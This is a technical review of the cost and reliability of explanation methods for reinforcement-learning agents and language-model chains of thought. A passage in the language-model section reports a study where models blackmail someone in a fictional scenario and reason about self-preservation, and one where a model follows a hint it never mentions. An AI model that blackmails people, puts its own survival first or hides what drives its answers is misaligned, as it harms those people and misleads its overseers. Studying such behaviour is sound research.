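The exploration policy takes the most resources to obtain. Frost and colleagues used a hard-coded one that picked a reachable square at random and walked to it, which requires knowing the map. In an unfamiliar environment, the analyst would have to train an exploration policy first. Ten random starting squares have a 94% chance of including at least one in a room that makes up a quarter of the map, but only a 10% chance of including one in a region that makes up 1% of it.

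Frost and colleagues trained an agent in one room of a four-room grid, showed people ten videos, and asked them to identify how it would behave when started in a different room. People chose correctly 36.4% of the time after seeing the detours, 14.6% after seeing the moments when the agent was most certain of its action, and 4% after seeing ordinary episodes. Guessing would give 33.3%, so the detours mainly kept people from being misled. One incorrect option showed an agent that always succeeded, which people probably expected after watching ten successes.

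Each group had only ten participants, who answered ten questions each, so 36.4% is not reliably different from guessing. On a second task, predicting whether the agent would succeed, the groups scored between 63% and 69% and did not differ significantly. Frost and colleagues suggest that developers who know the agent might benefit more than the online workers in their study.

### Searching for a state where the agent would act differently

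RACCER, Gajcin and Dusparic's method, finds what would have to change for the agent to choose a given alternative action. It looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one where the policy chooses that action. The search favors sequences that are short, that the agent would be likely to follow, and that reliably produce the desired result despite the environment's randomness.

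RACCER's search builds a tree of possible futures by repeatedly picking a promising state and trying every action from it. To test how reliable a sequence of actions is, RACCER replays it ten times from the original state and counts how often the policy then chooses the desired action. This requires a resettable simulator and policy queries. RACCER also uses the agent's action values to estimate how likely the agent is to follow the sequence. An agent without action values would need a substitute for them, although Gajcin and Dusparic describe RACCER as working for any model.

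The settings allowed 300 iterations and sequences of up to 20 actions. The dragon game has six actions to try per iteration: four moves, shooting and chopping. One explanation can therefore take up to 300 × 6 × 10 × 20 = 360,000 environment steps. The counterfactuals the method found were apparently about three actions away on average, so the usual number is probably closer to 70,000.

Ten replays are few for choosing between hundreds of candidates. A sequence that works 80% of the time has an 11% chance of working in all ten replays, and among 20 such sequences, there is a 90% chance that at least one does. The winner's measured reliability is therefore likely to be too high. Replaying only the winner another 185 times would give an unbiased estimate to within 0.1 and add well under 4,000 steps.

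Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, which trains a generative network to turn a state into one where the agent would act differently. The network always produces a state, but the agent often doesn't take the desired action in it. RACCER discards such states and sometimes returns nothing.

| Environment and agent | RACCER, valid answers | GANterfactual-RL, valid answers |
|---|---|---|
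| Dragon game, fully trained | 75.4% | 58% |
| Dragon game, partly trained | 77.6% | 55% |
| Frozen Lake, fully trained | 80.75% | 46% |
| Frozen Lake, partly trained | 43.5% | 20% |

Many of RACCER's failures were on questions that had no answer, because a well-trained agent would never take the action asked about. With fully trained agents, RACCER failed to find an existing answer in 8.6% of cases in the dragon game and in 5 of 400 cases (1.25%) in Frozen Lake. The paper gives the Frozen Lake figure as 0.0125% by mistake.

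In the user study, 121 people passed the attention checks. Those who saw RACCER's explanations correctly predicted the agent's action 76.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the other group, a statistically significant difference. When choosing which of two agents suited a stated preference, RACCER's group was right 53.2% of the time and the other group 58.6%, but this difference wasn't significant. The study had no group without explanations, so neither result shows how much either method helped.

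*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes two later versions of RACCER. RACCER-Advance replaces the tree search with an evolutionary algorithm to reduce computation. RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and looks for different past actions that would have changed the present decision. Rewinding requires a saved copy of the earlier state, or an environment predictable enough to reach it again.

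### Language models as policies

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can be treated as a policy whose state is all the text so far and whose action is the next token, sentence or paragraph. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. Before answering, many models write a chain of thought that can run to thousands of tokens.

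To explain a chain of thought using rollouts, the analyst cuts the text at some point, lets the model continue from there many times, and records the final answers. Comparing the answers from cuts just before and just after a sentence shows how much that sentence changed the probability of each answer.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, generated 100 continuations for every sentence in 20 solutions that a 14-billion-parameter model gave to mathematics problems. They chose ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, because a sentence can't change an answer that is already certain. They used one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem.

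The solutions averaged 144.2 sentences and 4,208 tokens, with about 14,400 continuations per solution. If each continuation is about as long as the text it replaces, it averages 2,100 tokens. Explaining one solution then takes about 30 million tokens, roughly 7,200 times as many as the model needed to write it, and explaining all 20 takes about 600 million. The continuations sampled just after one sentence also serve as those from just before the next, which halves the total.

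Bogdan and colleagues measure a sentence's effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(A) ln [p(A) / q(A)]

where p(A) is the probability of answer A when the model writes something else in place of the sentence, and q(A) is its probability when the sentence stays. If two answers are equally likely without the sentence and have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with it, the divergence is 0.51.

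The replacement sentence often means the same as the original, in which case the comparison reveals little. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning, using a separate model to measure similarity. This can discard most of the samples. If only one continuation in ten begins with a different meaning, getting 100 usable continuations would take 1,000 samples.

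Fewer samples also increase the score, because chance differences always count as positive divergence. For a sentence that has no effect on a choice between two answers, the average score is about 0.01 with 100 samples on each side and about 0.055 if one side has only ten.

### What resampling has found

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered earlier work affected the final answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern in a second model. Bias from small samples probably doesn't explain the pattern. Replacements for calculations were less likely to differ in meaning, so this bias would tend to inflate the scores of calculations.

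In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 needs only three binary digits and the other four 6s need four each. The model's early reasoning counts four for all five, which would give 20. The chance of a correct answer falls until sentence 13, where the model switches to converting the number to decimal, and then rises sharply.

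An older method stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. If an answer takes ten tokens, sampling 100 answers per sentence takes about 144,000 tokens for a whole solution, instead of 30 million. But this method misses sentence 13, because the model hasn't yet done the calculation that the sentence leads to. It also ranks the sentence types differently, with calculations at the top.

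Other substitutes need access to the model's internals. Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model from attending to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence. This generates no new text, but it takes about one pass over the text per sentence, or roughly 600,000 tokens for an average solution. The results had an average correlation of 0.20 with those from resampling, although the two methods measure partly different things. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) uses extra forward passes during training to estimate the importance of parts of a model's output, which added 32–74% to the computation.

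*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) defines a step's importance as its advantage, which is the expected reward after the step minus the expected reward just before it. The reward is 1 if the model reaches the same final answer as in the original text and 0 otherwise. Unlike the filtered comparison, this measure includes replacements that mean the same thing as the original step. A step that the model nearly always writes therefore has an advantage near zero, even if the answer depends on it. Similarly, going East in state 1 of the gridworld has an advantage of 6 − 6 = 0 because the policy always does it, whereas HXP gives it an importance of 1.

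Du and colleagues ran 50 continuations from each step to estimate the chance of reaching the answer. When the chances at two steps are both near one half, the difference between their estimates has a standard error of 0.1, which is also the smallest change they wanted to detect. Testing each step separately at the usual 5% level would also produce about 30 false alarms in a text of 600 steps. They instead assumed that the chance stays level for a while and then jumps, and looked for the jumps. This combines the samples from neighbouring steps, so it takes fewer continuations per step, but it is less suited to a chance that rises gradually.

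Response length is still a limit. Models in "thinking" mode wrote hundreds of steps, and sometimes more than 1,000. A 600-step response takes 30,000 continuations, and Du and colleagues left out longer responses to save computation. This removed 19% of the responses. Their results for this mode may therefore not hold for the longest chains of thought, where an explanation would save a reader the most work.

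Resampling showed that few steps mattered much. In one response, two steps suggested checking for a mistake and looked about equally important. The first had no effect, but the second raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Other language models, asked to pick out the important steps from the text alone, beat a simple baseline but fell far short of the accuracy possible given the noise in the estimates. On this evidence, reading the text is a poor substitute for resampling, though it takes much less computation.

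Larger models and thinking mode improved accuracy mainly by increasing the share of responses that were already likely to be correct at the first step. Thinking raised that share from 24% to 61%. A step-by-step explanation can reveal little about those responses.

In both studies, reconsidering earlier work often mattered in correct solutions. Stating the final answer had the least effect in Bogdan and colleagues' study, but it was the type of step most likely to matter in the incorrect responses that Du and colleagues studied. Du and colleagues suggest that their models without thinking mode often invent a wrong answer at the end. The studies used different models and measures, so it's hard to tell how much each contributes to the disagreement.

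### When the model repeats what was removed

Removing a sentence from a chain of thought has little effect if the model writes the same thing later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled each time the content returned and counted the attempts needed to keep it out. They studied a fictional scenario in which four models blackmail someone, using 20 chains of thought per model and 100 continuations per sentence.

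It took one to four attempts to remove sentences about self-preservation, such as a statement that the model's survival comes first, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect. All the types of sentence had looked about equally important when the removed content was allowed to reappear.

One possible objection to this measure is that it selects continuations by what happens later in them. A continuation that soon reaches a decision has fewer chances to repeat the content, so the selected continuations might differ from the rest for reasons unrelated to the missing sentence.

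Macar and colleagues also compared two ways of inserting new content. Sentences written by hand or taken from other texts had little effect on the decision. Sentences that the model itself might have written at that point had a much larger effect, and for some types of content they eliminated blackmail. Like a blurred screen, a handwritten sentence creates a state that the policy would rarely or never produce by itself. Finding a sentence the model might have written takes more sampling. If one continuation in 200 expresses doubt, about 600 samples are needed for a 95% chance of finding one. Each sample is only one sentence of about 30 tokens, however, so the search takes little computation compared with measuring the effect.

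To study how a model judges job applications, Macar and colleagues generated 500 chains of thought for each version of an application, resampled only once from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences together. A single comparison of two yes-or-no decisions is almost all noise, but the average over 1,000 independent comparisons has a standard error of about 0.02. This design takes five times as many continuations as resampling one chain 100 times per sentence. It gives the typical effect of a kind of statement, such as a remark that the candidate is overqualified, but can't show which sentence decided a particular application.

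### Restoring text and restoring the world

A model that only generates text is unusually easy to reset because its whole state is the text so far. An analyst can save that text and continue from it as often as needed, and can also cache the computation for the shared beginning and reuse it for every continuation. The main obstacle is a provider that hides the chain of thought or doesn't let users continue from an edited one.

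Text is also easy to edit. Macar and colleagues took chains of thought that a model had written after seeing a hint about the answer, and added them sentence by sentence to a prompt without the hint. The model usually became gradually more likely to give the hinted answer as they added sentences, which suggests that the hint had influenced the reasoning throughout, even though the model never mentioned it.

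A model that uses tools also acts on files, databases, websites and people, and the text records only what the model saw of them. If an agent deletes a file at step 10, cutting the text back to step 9 doesn't restore the file, so a continuation that tries to read it will fail, and the analyst will underestimate the chance of success from step 9. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone at all, so running a hundred continuations from just before that step could send a hundred emails.

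If everything the agent can change is inside one virtual machine, the analyst can save a copy of the machine at each step and restore it along with the text. This makes the environment a resettable simulator again, but the rollouts are slow. For an episode of 50 tool calls, running 100 continuations from the state before each call would take about 125,000 further calls. At two seconds each, these would take nearly three days if run one after another.

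An analyst can instead replay the tools' recorded responses. This works only while a continuation makes the same calls as the original, but the analyst wants to see the continuations that differ. A second model could generate responses to the new calls, but the results would then also depend on how realistic those responses are.

Access to the real system doesn't guarantee a better answer about a past episode. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) compares several ways of estimating what data rate and delay a system controlled by a language-model agent would have had if the user had given a different instruction. The paper's CG method came closer to the true values on every measure than its IG method, even though IG requires access to the real system. This is probably because running the system again produces new random conditions, while the question is about those of the original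 episode.

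## Large experiments that train a second model

Methods that blur an Atari frame or resample a chain of thought need new computation for every explanation. Other methods, such as FastSVERL for Shapley values, first train a second model and then use it to produce each explanation, but that model may differ from the policy in important ways.

### Copying a policy into a decision tree

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of simple tests, such as whether x is below 1.5, so a person can trace the reason for any action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate a neural network policy, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). They chose trees mainly because software can prove properties of them, but other researchers have since used the approach for explanation.

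In each round, VIPER runs a policy in the environment for a batch of episodes, using the original policy in the first round and the latest tree after that. It queries the original policy for its action in every state visited, adds these labelled states to those from earlier rounds, and fits a new tree to a sample of the combined set. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) describes a final step in which VIPER tests the trees in additional rollouts and keeps the best one.

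Stored episodes alone aren't enough because the tree's mistakes lead it to states that the original policy rarely or never reaches. Suppose an analyst records three episodes of the gridworld and all start in state 2, which happens one time in eight. A tree fitted to them would go North everywhere. It would agree with the original policy on 6/7 of that policy's visits, but half of its own episodes would never end because it would keep walking into the wall in state 1. If VIPER runs this tree and cuts episodes off after 20 steps, about 87% of the visited states will be state 1. The original policy labels all of these East, and the next tree learns to go East in state 1. This requires ordinary interaction and policy queries, but no resets.

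VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake could be costly. It samples each state in proportion to

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the original policy's expected return from s, and Q(s, a) is its action value, as in the HIGHLIGHTS score. For a policy that always takes its highest-valued action, the two scores are the same. If the network has no action values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability as a substitute, although that reflects how strongly the policy prefers an action, which may have little to do with what a mistake would cost.

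Bastani and colleagues show that counting disagreements isn't enough by constructing an environment with two flawed policies. One differs from the best policy in a single state and earns no reward, while the other differs in almost every state and earns nearly all of it. They prove that a version of their algorithm with this weighting performs well if it imitates accurately in the critical states. The proof requires a convex loss, which trees don't have, so the evidence for VIPER itself is experimental.

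### How large the trees are and how well they match

For Atari Pong, VIPER used 80 rounds of 10 episodes. If an episode has 2,000 steps, those 800 episodes take 1.6 million environment steps and about as many policy queries. The resulting tree had 769 nodes and won every point over 50 test games, like the original network. The network took images as input, but the tree took a short list of numbers such as the ball's position and velocity, so the analyst also needed a way to extract those numbers from the screen.

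DAGGER, the older algorithm on which VIPER builds, ignores action values. Its tree needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score in Pong. To score 20 out of 21, DAGGER's tree needed 3,459 nodes and VIPER's needed 127. In cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, VIPER's tree needed only three nodes. But for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. A person could trace one decision through that tree but could hardly understand the whole tree.

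These results compare rewards, and two policies can earn the same reward while behaving differently. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in testing, but verification software found a starting position near the edge from which the tree could miss the ball. The original network didn't have this fault. Fifty successful test games would only have supported the conclusion, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below about 6%.

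Once the second model is trained, each explanation takes almost no computation. Bastani and colleagues also calculated, in under three seconds per state, how far the Pong tree's inputs can change before its action changes. Similar calculations for a neural network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes, and one ran for an hour without finishing. The tree's results describe the network only where the two agree.

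Recent work still uses large trees. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) allowed up to 1,024 leaves. The trees came close to the original policy's reward in most environments but fell far short in HalfCheetah and Walker2D, another simulated robot. In LunarLander the tree did much better than the original policy, which means it isn't a faithful explanation of that policy.

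Robots are difficult partly because their actions are continuous. A tree leaf with a constant output gives the same action in every state it covers, and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) defines the resulting error as the original action minus the tree's action. If the original steering varies from 0.2 to 0.6 within a leaf that always outputs 0.4, the error can reach 0.2.

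*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) measures agreement directly, as the share of 20,000 held-out states in which the tree and the network choose the same action. It fitted its trees to 100,000 state–action pairs from 1,000 episodes. The trees had about 1,800 internal nodes per agent at a depth of 15 and 4,200 at a depth of 20. If the network collected the held-out states, high agreement doesn't rule out the North-everywhere problem. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this in training by collecting states from both the agent and the tree.

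Small trees are easier to read but harder to fit. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible performance for their size. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) searches for a good small tree directly and clearly outperforms VIPER at small sizes. A tree found this way may be a better controller, but it can't explain the original policy because it doesn't imitate it. A VIPER variant called MoËT is more relevant here because it beat VIPER on fidelity to the policy as well as on reward, according to Saulières.

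### EDGE: finding decisive steps in recorded episodes

A tree explains individual actions, but it doesn't identify which of them decided an episode's outcome. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tries to identify those decisive actions from recorded states, actions and rewards alone, without access to the policy or a simulator.

EDGE trains a model to predict each episode's final reward. A recurrent network first summarises every step. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs, then assigns each step a value that reflects its similarity to other steps and episodes. The prediction is a weighted sum of these values, and the weights show which steps mattered.

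In the main version, the weights are the same for every episode, so step 57 is equally important in all of them. This makes sense only if similar things happen at similar times in each episode. To explain a particular episode, Guo and colleagues suggest also looking for steps that are strongly correlated with the important ones. They also tried separate weights for each episode, but fidelity was slightly worse.

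The experiments used 21,500 training episodes for Pong and about 32,000 for each of two games between simulated humanoid robots. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker, and in Kick-And-Defend, a kicker tries to score against a goalkeeper. Each You-Shall-Not-Pass episode has up to 200 steps, so the records for that game can contain 6.4 million steps. An exact Gaussian process would have to compare every pair of them, so EDGE uses 600 reference points instead.

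According to the supplement to *EDGE*, one pass through the training data took 7 minutes 20 seconds for Pong. Training took 100 passes, so the total is about 12 hours on a server with four graphics processors. The totals for the two robot games are about 12 and 10 hours. After training, each explanation took at most 0.002 seconds.

EDGE correctly predicted the winner in at least 99% of test episodes. The task is easier than that figure suggests, because the last few frames of a Pong episode show who missed the ball. EDGE's data also doesn't include what would have happened after a different action, so it can give a large weight to a step that reveals the result without having caused it. The same concern applies to *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023), which predicts returns from videos without action labels and then masks parts of each video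 to find the critical states.

### Testing whether the steps were decisive

Guo and colleagues' fidelity test does require the environment. It takes the steps that a method ranks highest, finds the longest unbroken run among them, and replays the recorded actions up to the start of that run. The agent then acts randomly for the length of the run and finishes the episode with its own policy. In the form where higher is better, the score is

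log(|d| / d_max) − log(l / L)

where d is the change in the final reward, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the run, and L is the length of the episode.

The score rewards short runs as well as large effects. A run that covers 5% of the episode and changes the reward by half the maximum on average scores log(0.5/0.05), or about 2.3. A run that covers 20% and always changes the reward by the maximum scores only log(1/0.2), or about 1.6. Favoring short runs is reasonable for finding concise explanations, but it means the score doesn't directly measure how much the selected steps mattered.

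EDGE had the best fidelity score in all three of its main games. Guo and colleagues also made the agent act randomly at the 30 time steps that each method most often ranked as critical. In Pong, this reduced the agent's win rate by 65 percentage points for EDGE's steps and by at most 30 for other methods' steps. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the reduction was 35 points for EDGE and 34 for an ordinary attention model, which was not a significant difference. The difference in Kick-And-Defend wasn't significant either.

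### StateMask: learning where random actions do no harm

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network, the mask, to decide at each step whether the agent follows its own policy or acts randomly. The mask learns to randomise as many steps as it can while keeping the agent's expected return close to the original. A step's importance is the probability that the mask lets the agent follow its policy there. In Pong, for instance, the agent can act randomly while the ball is travelling towards the opponent, but not when the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle.

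Training requires running the agent in the environment and querying its policy, but not resets, gradients or value estimates. StateMask first runs 500 ordinary episodes to estimate the original return. The paper lists between 800 training steps for cart-pole and 80 million for the strategy game StarCraft II. These steps could be environment steps or weight updates. Explaining an episode afterwards takes one evaluation of the mask per step.

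The masks preserved the agents' returns fairly well, with an average error of 5.2% over ten games and a maximum of 15% in the card game DouDizhu. StateMask also had the highest fidelity scores in all ten. The table shows how much the agent's win rate fell, in percentage points, when it acted randomly at the 10% of steps that each method ranked most important. The value-based column gives the better of two methods that use the agent's value estimates.

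| Game | StateMask training steps | EDGE | Value-based | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20,000 | 63.0 | 36.2 | 84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 20 million | 2.6 | 28.9 | 35.9 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 20 million | 10.5 | 28.3 | 28.4 |
| Connect4 | 400,000 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 35.4 |
| Breakthrough | 2 million | 6.5 | 18.9 | 88.7 |
| DouDizhu | 800,000 | 0.3 | 25.2 | 29.9 |
| StarCraft II | 80 million | 70.0 | 77.3 | 83.0 |

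These tests suit StateMask particularly well because it learns where random actions affect the return, and both tests measure the effect of random actions. EDGE has only recordings, so it cannot learn this. The comparison still shows people who can run the environment how much they would lose by relying on recordings alone. But the table has no column for randomly chosen steps, which would show how much damage comes from randomizing an arbitrary 10% of actions.

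EDGE's results also vary between papers. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, Guo and colleagues reduced the win rate by 29 points by randomising 20 steps in episodes of up to 200 steps, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured a fall of only 2.6 points for EDGE when they randomised 10% of steps. The two papers may have used different opponents or ways of choosing the steps, so neither number is a reliable general measure of EDGE's quality.

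StateMask can overlook important steps in two ways. Cheng and colleagues point out that a good action and a bad one in the same episode can cancel out. If randomising one loses a point and randomising the other gains a point, the return stays the same and the mask can randomise both. The mask can also overlook a step when another step is interchangeable with it. If the agent has two chances to score and needs only one, randomising either chance leaves the return unchanged but randomising both does not, so the mask may label one important and the other unimportant.

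In a survey of 41 people, 71% preferred StateMask's explanations of a nearly optimal agent and 59% preferred its explanations of a weaker one. Participants chose the explanation that best matched their intuition, so the survey shows that the selected steps looked plausible but not that they were correct.

### RICE: resuming training at the decisive steps

A developer who knows which steps decided an episode can train the agent further on them. In the StateMask paper, Cheng and colleagues replayed episodes to the start of the critical steps and resumed training from there. The gains were small, at 1.9 percentage points in Pong and 2.4 in You-Shall-Not-Pass. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that starting only from critical states makes the agent overfit to them, so its method mixes them with ordinary starting states.

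RICE randomly selects whether each training batch starts as usual or from a critical state. To start from a critical state, it first runs the policy for an episode, uses a mask to find the most important step, and resets the simulator to that state. RICE also gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. If half the batches start from a critical state and an episode has 1,000 steps, finding those states adds an average of 500 environment steps per batch.

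RICE trains its mask more simply than StateMask, by maximising the agent's return plus a small bonus α for each randomised step. With α = 0.01, randomising a step is worthwhile whenever it lowers the expected return by less than 0.01, so α sets how large the loss must be before the mask keeps the agent's action. Cheng and colleagues report that this mask has similar fidelity to StateMask's and takes much less time to train.

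The simpler objective assumes that, in every state, random actions are on average no better than the policy's own. This is plausible for a good agent, but it fails in states where the agent makes a bad enough mistake, and these are probably the states that most interest a developer looking for faults. The StateMask paper had already tested a design that only maximised the return, and found that it gave less faithful explanations of poorly trained agents. RICE's similar fidelity scores therefore don't show which mask is better for debugging.

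Cheng and colleagues tested RICE in four simulated robot games and four applications, including autonomous driving and cyber defence. RICE improved agents more than StateMask's original method did. It also did better than resetting to randomly chosen states that the agent had visited, which is good evidence that the mask identifies useful states to practise from. This result doesn't show that the mask explains the original failures correctly, because practice can help in states that didn't cause them. The refined agent is a new policy, so explaining it would require training a new mask.

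### Summarising a policy as a graph

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) represents a whole policy as a graph. Each node is a group of similar states, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another. The graph shows what the agent does in a situation and what usually happens next. The method applies to deterministic policies and requires a value function and a set of observed transitions, which can come from training.

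In the gridworld, a natural graph has one node for state 1, where the agent goes East, and another for states 2, 3 and 4, where it goes North. State 1 always leads to the North node. From there, the agent stays in the same node two-thirds of the time and reaches the goal one-third of the time. The graph correctly predicts that reaching the goal from state 2 takes three moves on average, but it gives a one-third chance of getting there in one move, which is impossible. Grouping the states made the graph smaller but discarded the agent's position in the column.

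The number of episodes determines which nodes and arrows appear. A situation the agent seldom reaches can be missing from the records, just as a rare failure can be missing from a set of rollouts. The last column below uses the earlier figure of 738 samples for an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, and assumes that each episode visits the node at most once.

| Share of episodes that reach the node | Missing after 100 episodes | Missing after 1,000 episodes | Episodes for an average of 738 visits |
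|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | almost never | 7,380 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 73,800 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 738,000 |

A graph can therefore look complete long before its probabilities are reliable. An analyst can estimate how much the graph is missing by counting the groups that appear only once. If 1,000 independently drawn visits include 30 such groups, about 3% of further visits will probably fall outside the graph. Larger groups need fewer episodes because their states share data, but they hide more differences between those states.

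Training data may cover more states than the final policy's episodes, but its transitions need filtering. If the gridworld agent sometimes tried North in state 1 while learning, but the final policy chooses another action there, those attempts don't show where the final policy goes from state 1. The analyst can query the policy and keep only the steps where the recorded action matches the policy's choice.

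Topin and Veloso report that their graphs reliably captured the relationships in the family of environments they tested. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that the size of the explanations grew linearly while the number of states grew exponentially, but this tested readability computationally, without human participants. Later work tries other ways to form the groups. For example, *ASAP* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2023) uses attention, a neural network technique for weighting parts of an input.

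Most of the work in building a graph is collecting transitions and, if the agent has no value function, learning one. Reading an explanation from the finished graph takes almost no computation. If the user asks about a situation that isn't in the graph, the analyst needs more episodes, or a simulator that can start the agent in that situation.

### Changing the environment until the expected behaviour appears

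*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (2022) describes a method for explaining why an agent didn't behave as a user expected. The method takes the expected behaviour, a model of the environment, and a set of possible changes to that model, called transforms. It looks for a transform that makes the expected behaviour appear. For example, if a taxi takes a detour, and removing a wall from the model makes the detour disappear, the wall explains the detour. The model can be incomplete, and the agent doesn't need to have used one.

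Testing a change may require a new policy, because the existing one learned to act in the original environment. The gridworld policy chooses actions by coordinates, so it would still go East from state 1 if someone opened a square above it. A newly trained agent could go either way, because both routes to the goal would then take four moves. Watching one new agent could therefore give the wrong answer, so the explainer should check whether the expected action is now among the best actions.

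The number of candidates grows quickly when an explanation can combine several changes. With 20 possible changes, there are 20 single changes, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. If each candidate requires training a new agent for a million environment steps, testing all 1,350 would take 1.35 billion steps. Trying single changes first can end the search early. In a small environment with a known transition model, dynamic programming can find each new policy without training.

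An agent trained for one altered environment can help answer other questions about the same change, so a developer who expects many questions could prepare a library of policies. A question about a change outside the library would still require more training.

Even a successful search explains the original policy only indirectly. It shows that removing the wall makes the expected behaviour a good choice, which is a convincing explanation if the original agent acts optimally. If the agent took the detour because of a quirk in its training, a well-trained agent in the altered environment would still drive straight, and the explainer would wrongly attribute the detour to the wall. Training another agent in the unaltered environment would be a useful control, because if that agent also drives straight, the wall can't be the explanation.

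## Studies that work from recorded data without a simulator

An analyst may have only records of past decisions when new trials could cause harm. Training an extra agent in a taxi game puts no one at risk, but every trial in a hospital would mean treating a patient, and a bad trial in a chemical plant could damage the reactor. The people or older controllers that made the recorded decisions followed a different policy from the one that needs explaining.

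*Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) studies treatment for acute hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure) using public intensive-care records. Each state has 29 clinical variables, and each action is one of 16 combinations of doses of fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The reward depends on the patient's next blood pressure. The goal was to estimate how well patients would do under a policy that always gives the most common treatment among the 50 most similar recorded cases.

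Such records are enough for several of the methods described earlier. An analyst can query the policy on recorded states to make saliency maps or fit a decision tree, although the tree is then trained on states that the doctors' decisions produced. Estimating what the policy would achieve is harder, because the records contain only the results of the doctors' choices. Doctors may also act on things that nobody recorded. If they give the strongest drug to patients who look unwell, the drug can seem harmful in the records, and the recorded variables may not be enough to remove that bias.

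### Importance sampling

Importance sampling uses data from one policy to estimate averages under another. Let p(x) be the probability that the policy being explained produces an episode x, let q(x) be the same probability for the policy that produced the log, and let f(x) be the episode's return. Then

Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [ p(x) / q(x) ] × f(x)

The left side is the expected return of the policy being explained. The right side is an average over logged episodes, with each return multiplied by the weight p(x)/q(x).

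An episode's probability is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by the probabilities of the action and of the next state. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy, so everything else cancels in the ratio:

w = Π π(sₜ, aₜ) / b(sₜ, aₜ)

where b is the logging policy and the product runs over the steps of the episode.

Suppose a log of the five-state gridworld comes from a policy that chooses East or North with equal probability in state 1 and goes North everywhere else. Half of the episodes from state 1 go East immediately, which gives them a return of 6 and a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. The rest go North in state 1, which the policy being explained never does, so their weight is 0. The weighted average is ½ × 2 × 6 = 6, which is correct. Without weights, the average return from state 1 would be 5.

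Importance sampling needs no simulator or transition model, but it does need the logging policy's action probabilities. A controller can record these probabilities as it acts. If the data are doctors' dosing decisions, the analyst has to estimate the probabilities from the records, which adds another source of error.

The weights average 1 but can vary widely. As a rule of thumb, the effective sample size of N weighted episodes is about N divided by the mean squared weight. If the steps are independent, an episode's mean squared weight is the product of the mean squared weights of its steps. The table uses an assumed mean squared weight of 1.2 per step.

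| Steps | Mean squared weight | What 10,000 logged episodes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 8,333 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 1,615 |
| 20 | 38 | 261 |
| 50 | 9,100 | 1 |

The two policies can be fairly similar and still give a value of 1.2. A deterministic policy gives this value if it agrees with the logged action 83% of the time. At that rate, only one logged episode in 9,100 follows the policy for all 50 steps, and the rest get a weight of zero. Weighting each reward by only the actions taken so far reduces the problem for early rewards but not for late ones.

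### FastSVERL's one-step weight

FastSVERL, which trains networks to estimate Shapley values, needs states in the proportions in which the policy visits them. For cases where new interaction is impossible, Beechey and Şimşek propose using states from the agent's replay buffer and multiplying the loss for each one by

π(sₜ, aₜ) / πₜ(sₜ, aₜ)

where πₜ is the earlier version of the policy that took the recorded action. This weight covers a single step, so it doesn't grow with the length of the episode. If its mean square is 1.2, then 10,000 states are still worth about 8,300.

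The derivation in the paper starts from the correct weight, which is a state's share of visits under the final policy divided by its share in the buffer. Both shares are unknown, so Beechey and Şimşek use the ratio of action probabilities as an approximation. But this ratio doesn't correct the distribution of states. In any state s, its average over the recorded actions is

Σ πₜ(s, a) × π(s, a) / πₜ(s, a) = Σ π(s, a) = 1

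as long as the earlier policy sometimes takes every action that the final policy takes. The loss for a state doesn't depend on which action the agent took there, so on average the weighting leaves the loss unchanged and only adds noise.

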